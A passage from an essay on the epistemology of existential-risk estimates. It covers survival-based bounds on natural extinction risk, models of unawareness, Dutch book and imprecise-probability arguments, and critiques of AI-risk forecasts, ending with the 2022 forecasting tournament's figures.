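This is a problem for step 2, which denies that anyone has a justified probability for a particular catastrophe. An upper limit on the total risk is also an upper limit on each risk included in it. The 200,000-year record set an upper limit on the probability of extinction by asteroid before anyone knew asteroids were dangerous, and it does the same for natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

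The limit is of little use for new technology, because the calculation works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humans have lived with volcanoes for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons only since 1945. Applying the same formula and one-in-ten standard to those 81 years rules out only an annual extinction risk from nuclear weapons above about 3%. A risk just below that would still very probably kill everyone within a century.

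Some dangers are only partly natural, such as a disease that arises in the wild and then spreads by aeroplane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the limit on natural extinction risk still constrains estimates of these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times under the strictest limit.

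### Can survivors trust the calculation?

Only survivors can make this calculation. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) points out that any observers must find that their own species has survived so far. A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows how this leads survivors to underestimate danger. For example, if half of a thousand inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe that has a 90% chance of wiping out the inhabitants, about 550 planets will still be inhabited afterwards, and only about 50 of those will have had a catastrophe. Survivors who calculated the rate from the planets still inhabited would get about 9%, when the true rate was 50%.

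Ord answers that survivors can still observe how long they have survived. If extinction rates were high, most of the few species that lived long enough to do science would have developed it quickly, so they would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. Arden Koehler objected in the same interview that a species with a much shorter history would not have had time to become clever enough to ask. Ord conceded that this complicates the argument.

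Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the objection matters by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this ability has the same probability of arriving every year. The limits on the extinction rate then rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly the ability arrives on average. The distortion grows if the ability needs a long series of steps, or becomes much more likely as time passes. In the extreme case, every species needs the same amount of time. If that time is 195,000 years, everyone who can do the calculation has survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years count as evidence and the limit is useless.

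According to the paper, the extreme case is implausible because it allows enormous luck in survival but none in the speed of development. The paper also cites archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools were widespread in Europe and western Asia by about 45,000 years ago, but that some appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Early art is far from science, so this shows only that the timing of one step can vary greatly. Evidence from other species is more convincing, because our being here to ask the question depends little on whether they survived. The paper's highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

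### Reasoning about unawareness

Logicians and economists have tried to describe exactly what someone can know about their own unawareness. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, represents the possible states of the world as a set, Ω, and an event E as some of those states. KE is the set of states in which a person knows that E has happened. Rathke makes two assumptions:

- Truth: people know only what is true, so KE lies inside E.
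- Monotonicity: if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F.

Most models also assume that the person always knows Ω, the trivial event that some state is the case. Rathke drops this assumption and uses ¬KΩ, the states in which the person does not know Ω, to represent a lack of complete knowledge. Suppose the person knows that she is in ¬KΩ. By Truth, she is in it. But ¬KΩ is part of Ω, so by Monotonicity she also knows Ω, which means that she is not in ¬KΩ. This is a contradiction, so she can never know that she is in ¬KΩ. Rathke concludes that she cannot know whether she knows everything.

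Learning more does not solve the problem. Someone who learns of a new event knows that her knowledge was incomplete before, but not whether it is complete now. After 1938, physicists could see that any list of dangers from 1930 had a gap, but they could not infer from this whether a list from 1940 had one.

The theorem supports step 1 less than it seems to, because it is about knowledge, and a person who cannot know that her list is incomplete can still have excellent evidence that it is. The model also represents an incomplete list poorly. Every event in the model implies Ω, so by Monotonicity a person who does not know Ω knows nothing at all, whereas the scientists of 1930 knew a great deal even though they had not heard of fission.

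Other models describe how people should change their minds after a surprise. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more than before. The governor had not considered this possibility, so none of the explanations he believed in could account for the result. Ordinary updating fails here because it only shifts belief among explanations that already have some probability. The model therefore includes a second set of beliefs for use when the first set fails, and the governor doesn't need to know in advance what they are. He could learn from his mistake because he survived it, but nobody would survive extinction, so people have to learn about existential risks from smaller disasters and near misses.

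A related model, by Vierø and the economist Edi Karni, includes a rule that adding a possibility to the list should lower the probabilities of the old ones without changing their ratios. If nuclear war seemed ten times as likely as an asteroid strike before somebody thought of a new danger, it should still seem ten times as likely afterwards. Most surprises would then leave comparisons between known dangers unchanged, but the rule cannot hold in every case. The discovery of nuclear winter gave people a reason to think nuclear war more likely to end humanity, but no reason to change their minds about asteroids.

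### Writing and pricing scenarios

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce unawareness about advanced AI. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their inspiration is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to price attacks that have never occurred. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium across the city, and each insurer must estimate its losses.

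In the proposed system, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios about AI. A separate team of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how often each event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it and write another scenario. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If the event later happens, it moves to the observed group.

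The paper compares this system with an analyst who writes no scenarios and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. If imagined disasters happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose such a disaster happens once a century and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and an analyst who notices 30% of the risk underestimates that loss by $70 million a year.

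This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model assumes that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero, and the paper admits that there is "no reality check" on events that have never happened. If vivid stories make underwriters overestimate risks, an analyst who ignores the stories could be more accurate. This is partly why Carpenter and colleagues want the people who set the prices to be independent of the people who write the stories. The system also measures losses in money, which suits a bomb in Atlanta better than human extinction, after which nobody could file a claim.

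The model treats the remaining unimagined events as given and cannot estimate their size. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left. They add that an AI system with harmful aims might prefer exactly the actions that nobody has imagined.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests a different weakness. Wells and Szilard had described the scenario by 1933, but the best-qualified people still misjudged how likely it was. Even in 1939, after the discovery of fission, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", as Wiblin and colleagues note, but within four years he was running the first nuclear reactor.

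## Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

By Szilard's account, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, Fermi said about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Nobody had ever produced a chain reaction, so Fermi had no record of past attempts to count. According to step 2 of the argument, he had no justified probability to give. Whether step 2 is right depends partly on what a probability is.

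### Frequencies and credences

On one view, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. About half the tosses of a fair coin land heads, and a fairly stable share of eighty-year-olds die each year. Human extinction seems to have no probability in this sense, because it can happen only once and so there is no series to count.

Some unprecedented events have probabilities. If you shuffle a pack of cards well, the order you get has almost certainly never occurred before, yet its probability is about 1 in 8 × 10^67. We can calculate this because we know how the event is built from familiar parts. Similarly, nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers know roughly how many large objects cross the Earth's orbit and how they move, so they can estimate how often one should hit. They can't work out in the same way whether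 people would survive the dark skies and failed harvests afterwards.

On the other view, a probability is a credence. Uranium either could sustain a chain reaction or could not, so Fermi's 10% described how strongly he expected one, given what he knew in 1939. People can have credences about anything they are unsure of, including facts that are already fixed. Someone who has never looked up the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi can reasonably have a credence of 1 in 10 that it is 7, although there is only one such digit and it never changes.

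People can therefore have credences about unprecedented events. A defender of step 2 has to argue that such a credence would be unjustified, or that a sensible person could do without one.

### The betting argument

The betting argument for consistent credences comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out in detail. De Finetti equated a person's credence in a claim with the price at which they would be willing to either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

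Suppose a forecaster has these credences about the deadliest disaster of the next fifty years:

- It will be a war: 0.3
- It will be a pandemic: 0.3
- It will be a war or a pandemic: 0.5

A bookmaker sells her the first two bets for 30 cents each and buys the third from her for 50 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If the disaster is a war or a pandemic, she collects $1 on the matching bet and pays out $1 on the third. If it is anything else, none of the bets pays out. She loses 10 cents in every case, although each bet looked fair to her.

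She broke the rule that when two outcomes exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers call bets like these a Dutch book. The Dutch book theorem is that a bookmaker can make one against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the rules.

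Ramsey and de Finetti both thought that the underlying problem was a kind of inconsistency. The forecaster's credences would be inconsistent even if she refused to bet, or if the bookmaker took the other side of all three bets by mistake and she was certain to win 10 cents. For example, a government with her credences would pay more for two insurance policies, one against war and one against pandemics, than for a single policy covering both, though the protection would be the same.

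The forecaster could protect herself by lowering her first two credences to 0.25 each or by raising the third to 0.6, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one change over the other.

Nor does it show that she must have a credence at all, since a person who names no price can't lose. Some philosophers respond by imagining that she must name prices and accept bets at them. Governments are in a somewhat similar position, because a government that doesn't fund an asteroid survey has in effect bet that it won't need one. But we can learn only a little from such a choice. If a government that cares only about money refuses to spend $1 million to prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1 in 1,000, but it may have no more definite opinion than that.

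The rules can also be too demanding, because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. The encyclopedia entry points out that if someone has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5, or no credence at all, seems more reasonable than certainty.

### Betting on extinction

A further problem with bets on extinction is that a bet paying $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to the buyer, whatever the buyer's credence in extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. One remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. An optimist might hand over $100 today in return for $200 in thirty years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, this is a fair deal for a pessimist whose credence in extinction is 0.5. However, it also amounts to a loan at about 2.3% a year, so someone who expected no catastrophe might accept it as cheap credit.

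Bets on survival don't reveal how likely you think survival is, either. Suppose you can choose between a prize for your grandchildren if humanity survives the century, and the same prize if you draw a white marble from a bag of five white marbles and one black. You should choose the first whatever you think of humanity's chances, because the prize for drawing a white marble is worthless if everyone is dead.

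Comparing one danger with another works better. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone this century, and you can either dismantle it or remove all risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. If you would rather remove the pandemic risk, your credence that engineered pandemics will cause extinction this century is presumably above 1 in 1,000. This avoids the problem with money because the stakes are the same on both sides. The reliability of your answer still depends on how much you know about pandemics.

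### Knight, Keynes and Savage

Knight emphasized uncertainty that nobody can measure, but he thought that people still form estimates and act on them. He added that they express such an estimate as a probability, in the form of so many successes in so many trials. He denied only that the number measures anything like a frequency.

Keynes's view supports step 2 better. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, one that he thought often has no numerical value. He believed that we can measure some probabilities and rank others without measuring them, but that we can't compare some pairs at all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief).

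A nuclear war this century is at least as likely as one that kills everyone, because the second is a case of the first. We know this without having a number for either. But if someone asks whether an attack by aliens is more likely than a physics experiment that destroys the planet, Keynes could say that there is no answer, without having to say that they are equally likely.

This supports step 2 where the evidence is very poor, but it gives step 3 only limited support, since some dangers may still be comparable. Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and thought people could establish grounds for belief by combining several lines of reasoning and considering how much evidence they had. He thought that life expectancy was only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. Even for a European war, whose probability he saw no way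 to calculate, he thought that the need to act forces practical people to behave as if they had calculated the odds.

The best-known theory on the other side is the statistician L. J. Savage's, from 1954. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between actions follow certain rules, the person chooses as if they had a single set of credences and were maximising expected value. One rule is that the person must either prefer one of any two actions or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) argues that this leaves out being undecided, which is different from being indifferent. An extra $10 in salary should make you prefer one of two jobs if you were indifferent between them, but it probably won't if you couldn't compare them.

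Savage also limited the theory to what he called small worlds, an idea Walker explained to Deutsch by drawing on the economist Ken Binmore's book *Rational Decisions*. In a small world you can "look before you leap", while in a large world you have to cross each bridge when you come to it. Walker's examples of large worlds were high finance and the macroeconomy. The long-term future of humanity is surely another, since it may include dangers nobody has thought of.

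So Savage's theorem can't show that a rational person must have a precise credence about extinction. But credences can still be useful outside small worlds, which is where people make almost every real decision. A couple buying a house can't list everything that might happen there, but they should still ask how likely the nearby river is to flood.

### Acting on the best explanation

Deutsch goes further and rejects the use of credences to measure how well evidence supports a theory. He told Walker that he does not object to Bayes' theorem or conditional probabilities. For example, if you discover that your milkman was born in the same small village as you, it helps to work out how surprising that is before you decide he is stalking you. But Deutsch denies that theories have probabilities, because he regards them as conjectures that nobody can justify.

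He cites a proof that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. Their idea is easiest to see with two coins. Let the theory be that both will land heads, which has a probability of 1/4. If we see the first coin land heads, the probability of the theory rises to 1/2, so the evidence seems to support it. But we can split the theory into two claims:

- The first coin lands heads.
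- If the first coin lands heads, so does the second.

The evidence proves the first claim. The second claim, which is the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence, had a probability of 3/4 before the toss, because it is false only if the coins land heads and then tails. Its probability is now 1/2, so the evidence has made it less probable.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is not a good reason to give up credences. The probability of the "if" claim started high because the claim counts as true whenever the first coin lands tails, and seeing heads ruled those cases out. To make a decision, we would want to know how likely the second coin is to land heads. With fair coins, that probability stays at 1/2. If both coins came from a mint that we suspected of making biased coins, seeing the first land heads would make us more confident that the second would too. Forecasts of catastrophes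 are about events, as are the asteroid probabilities that Deutsch accepts.

Deutsch recommends acting on the best explanation that has survived criticism, rather than on credences. He would not step in front of a car on the motorway on the theory that it might be a hologram, because that theory looks false. This is sensible, but it helps less when several explanations survive. In 1939 nobody had refuted either Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction or Szilard's hopes for one. Deutsch could say that we should criticise the proposals for action instead, and that starting research on uranium survived criticism better than doing nothing. But one obvious criticism of the research was that it would probably waste money, and to answer that we need some idea of how probable that outcome was.

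### The principle of indifference

One way to assign a credence without evidence is to use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal credence when nothing favours one over another. For example, it gives each face of a die that looks symmetrical a credence of one in six. With catastrophes, it is much less clear what should count as one possibility.

Suppose we know that an existential catastrophe will happen but have no idea of the cause, so we list war, a pandemic, AI and "anything else". The principle gives each of them a probability of 1/4. Then somebody points out that a pandemic could arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or be a deliberate attack, and splits that entry into three. There are now six possibilities, so the probability of a pandemic rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and the probability of war falls from 1/4 to 1/6, even though we have learned nothing about either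 and have only rewritten the list.

We can't always avoid this by finding the "natural" list. Suppose all we know about a kind of disaster is that it happens on average once every 100 to 1,000 years. If we treat every average gap in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the average gap is longer than 550 years. But we could also describe the disaster by its yearly rate, which is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If we treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance that the average gap is longer than 550 years is only about 9%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same problem comes up in climate science, where researchers can describe ice in a cloud by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls.

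The philosopher Jon Williamson replies that our choice of language reflects some of our evidence. That may be true of dice, where we have good reasons to treat the six faces as the possibilities. But if we have evidence about pandemics, it would be better to argue about it directly than to build it into our list of possibilities.

Two popular rules of thumb, used on opposite sides of the dispute between Alexander and Cowen, have this problem too. One is to assign a probability of 50% to any claim about which you are totally uncertain. If you apply it separately to the claims that war, a pandemic, AI or an asteroid will end humanity this century, the probabilities add up to 200%, even though at most one of the claims can be true. The rule is more reasonable for a yes-or-no question in a language you don't understand. We always know something about real dangers, if only that people have survived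 for a very long time.

The other rule is that there are many possible futures, so each of them is unlikely. This is true of futures described in full detail, just as every order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely. But "humanity dies out" covers an enormous number of detailed futures, and so does "humanity survives". Many unlikely outcomes can add up to a likely one, which is why the top card is red half the time. Someone who counts extinction as one future and lists 999 ways to survive will conclude that extinction has a chance of 0.1%, while someone who counts survival as one future and lists 999 ways to die out will conclude that it has a chance of 99.9%.

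### Ranges instead of single numbers

The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact answer seems arbitrary. Elga defends exact credences, but many philosophers conclude that a credence can be imprecise, meaning that we should represent it by a range or set of probabilities. They often describe the set as a committee whose members each have exact credences compatible with the evidence.

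Suppose your probability for a claim is a range, from 0.2 to 0.6. You would pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and you would sell the bet for 60 cents or more. Between those prices you might do neither. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that refusing to give a single number in such a case can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one, rather than from confusion.

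Expressing credences as ranges can show how much evidence a person has. If you have seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, your credence in heads should be close to 0.5. If you know nothing about the coin, the principle of indifference also gives 0.5, but on much weaker grounds. With ranges, the first credence stays near 0.5 and the second runs from 0 to 1.

People who prefer exact credences reply that a credence of 0.5 about an unknown coin already differs from a credence of 0.5 about a known one in how it responds to new evidence. If you start by treating every bias as equally likely, one head moves your credence that the unknown coin will land heads next from 0.5 to about 0.67. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, another head moves it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin they know.

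Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example makes that preference harder to dismiss. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If credences must be exact, the first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of numbers fits both. If credences can be ranges, the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so these people are avoiding the bets with unknown odds. They may also suspect that whoever filled the urn is trying to cheat them, but that would be no reason to treat asteroids differently from volcanoes.

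A range can also follow from exact numbers. If two dangers each have a 10% chance of happening and we don't know how they are related, the chance that at least one happens is between 10%, if they always occur together, and 20%, if they never do. Anyone who adds up a list of existential risks and gives a single total has made an assumption about how those risks are related.

Two ranges of probability can be equally wide but reflect different evidence. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin compare a tennis match between two strangers with a match in which you know that one player is far better but not which one. For all you know, the chance that the player who serves first will win could be almost anything in both matches, but in the second you should expect it to be near 0 or 1. Some disagreements about AI look more like the second match, because one group of experts thinks the danger is very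 large and another thinks it is tiny.

Engineers have also found uses for this sort of representation. *The Geometry of Knowing* (Jah, 2026) compares two methods for tracking an orbiting object over two days, during which the object manoeuvres unexpectedly and the measurements contain an error. Both methods were accurate to about a metre by the end. The standard method, which uses ordinary probabilities, gave no lasting sign that anything had gone wrong, whereas the method that kept track of ignorance gave an earlier warning. However, a tracking system constantly receives new measurements that can reveal its errors, an opportunity we don't have with extinction.

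### Why "it could be anything" is a bad answer

If someone who accepts step 2 says that the probability of a catastrophe is somewhere between 0 and 1, they can never learn anything more about it. Suppose we find evidence that is nine times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by nine, so a committee member with a credence of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) moves to 0.5, and a member at 0.5 moves to 0.9. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 therefore becomes 0.5 to 0.9. But if the range is 0 to 1, it doesn't change, because the members at 0 and 1 stay where they are and some member ends up at every number in between.

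Philosophers call this belief inertia. A person who insists that the chance of an asteroid impact could be anything would have to say the same after a complete survey of the sky. Excluding probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the range still includes probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as you like. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this result, but pointed out that evidence can still change ranges nearly as wide. For example, a range of 0.01 to 0.99 becomes about 0.08 to 0.999 after the evidence above.

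But we then need a reason to start at 0.01. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the problem as a dilemma for people who adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. If they include every credence the evidence allows, new evidence may not change their range, and if they leave some out, they seem to go beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is widespread. Seamus Bradley defends ranges by comparing them with exact credences on three tests: whether credences fit together, whether they allow learning, and whether they depend on irrelevant details of how someone presents a question. He thinks exact credences do fairly well and some kinds of imprecise credence do better.

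Critics also object that new information can make a range wider. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

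Each member of the committee is reasoning correctly, since anyone sure of the claim would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads. It still seems strange that such useless information could undermine a good credence, but this oddity is not special to ranges. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that losing opinions in this way can be rational on a much broader class of theories.

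Elga's objection is more practical. Bet A loses $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but a person whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1 may turn down each bet when it is offered. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with ranges could forbid turning down both, but later acknowledged that at least one rule does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rule leads to counterintuitive choices in other cases.

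A simpler worry is that the ends of a range are as exact as any single number. If you can't say why your credence should be 0.3 and not 0.31, you probably can't say why your range should start at 0.2 and not 0.21. Evidence sometimes helps with one end, as the long record of human survival does for natural extinction, but for new technologies both ends are matters of judgment. Still, you can be unsure whether to start at 0.2 or 0.21 and have good reason to leave out 0.999. Similarly, Fermi might have had trouble defending 10% against 12%, but he had good reason not to call a chain reaction impossible.

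## How reliable the existing estimates are

Fermi got his answer about chain reactions within four years by building a reactor. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction that way, so whether such estimates deserve any trust depends on how people make them.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI deserve very little weight. Their claim is narrower than step 2. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and they don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them. They object to governments basing policy on these forecasts, partly because they think a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons. They also accept that better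 evidence could change their minds, though they don't expect such evidence soon.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: pointing to how often similar things have happened, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

### Past frequencies and theories

To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at the records of similar drivers, such as those of the same age in the same city. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases the insurer bases the estimate on. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car insurance, choosing a different one might change the estimate by only 20% or so.

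Choosing comparable past events is harder for political questions. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that you could still compare it to failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have suggested comparisons to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are much less similar to the event being forecast than Tetlock's comparisons were. A forecaster mostly needs to know whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than humans or lose control of it, and none of these comparisons shows that.

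Even a large number of past cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a fifty-year period. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and the numbers follow a regular curve. If the curve continues up to the world's population, the chance that a terrorist attack will kill everyone in the next fifty years is 3 in a billion. But titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven. A very slight bend in the curve would make the result a thousand times lower, and new technology could change it in either direction.

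A theory can sometimes take the place of past cases as the basis for an estimate. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he knows the suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Real estimates seldom have such a clear basis, but those for asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate roughly how large an impact would need to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests around the world. This is also an extrapolation, but asteroids follow known laws and don't make decisions. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion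 per year for a large impact.

Some researchers have also tried to build theories about AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimating that number. This approach is much less reliable than celestial mechanics, and even if it were right, it would help predict only when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

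A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed another difference between the asteroid and AI estimates. The asteroid figure has a clear baseline, in which nobody tries to stop an impact, and climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The baseline for AI is hard to define, because there is no danger unless people build the systems, and companies will put some work into making them controllable since customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters may therefore disagree because they assume different amounts of caution. They can state their assumptions and give separate estimates for rapid and slow progress in AI, so the reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong.

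### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a calculation as good as the astronomers' can mislead us when its answer is extremely small. Ord and colleagues imagine a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound, and in a billion arguments that looked watertight, we would expect many to contain mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

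P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost none of it comes from the report's calculation.

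An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

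If an argument gives a moderate probability, an unknown mistake in it could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so almost any doubt about the argument raises it. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should lower the estimate. The correction matters very little for larger risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It therefore makes almost no difference to someone who thinks the risk from AI is a few per cent, but it is a problem for anyone who claims to have proved that a danger is impossible.

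The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody can calculate. If we had made it 1 in 2 in the example, the total would have been about 1 in 2,000. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for their own mistakes must be guessing, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. However, a second argument can limit the guess if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For example, even if astronomers have made a serious mistake about asteroids, our species' long survival still puts a low limit on the total risk from natural dangers, but we have no comparable argument for AI.

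### Estimates from judgement

Most published estimates of existential risk from new technology rest on judgement. Toby Ord gave the best-known ones in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10.

Some forecasters try to make their judgements more careful by splitting a question into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and do enormous damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth. He multiplied four numbers:

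- Systems able to do this will be possible and affordable: 65%
- People will have strong incentives to build them: 80%
- Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones: 40%
- Some of the systems will seek power with very large effects: 65%

The result is about 14%. Splitting the estimate into four numbers makes it easier to see where someone disagrees with Carlsmith, but each number is a judgement, and multiplying them can add a new kind of error. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown some strength that will help in the later ones. Silver later acknowledged the estimate had been far too low.

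Another common mistake is to treat a fairly high probability as the modest choice, when knowing little about a danger is no reason to think it likely. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely an enormous eruption at Yellowstone is in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

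### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect judgements about existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting competitions, which were mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two.

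*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team and argued about the questions again. Finally, everyone saw what the other teams had written. Participants could change their forecasts after each round, and many spent dozens of hours on the task.

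The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions that would be resolved by 2024 or 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' answers. The idea is that if everyone else is thinking carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too, though knowing the other participants also helps.

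The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction before 2100, with a quarter of experts at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, with a quarter very close to zero and a quarter at 1% or more. The 75th-percentile expert estimate was therefore at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile superforecaster estimate.

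The table below compares Ord's 2020 figures with the superforecasters' medians, which the researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute published together. The two pandemic figures in the last column come from a survey after the tournament.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
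| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | – |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | – |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | – |
| Exploding stars | 0.0000001% | – |
| Total | about 17% | 1% |

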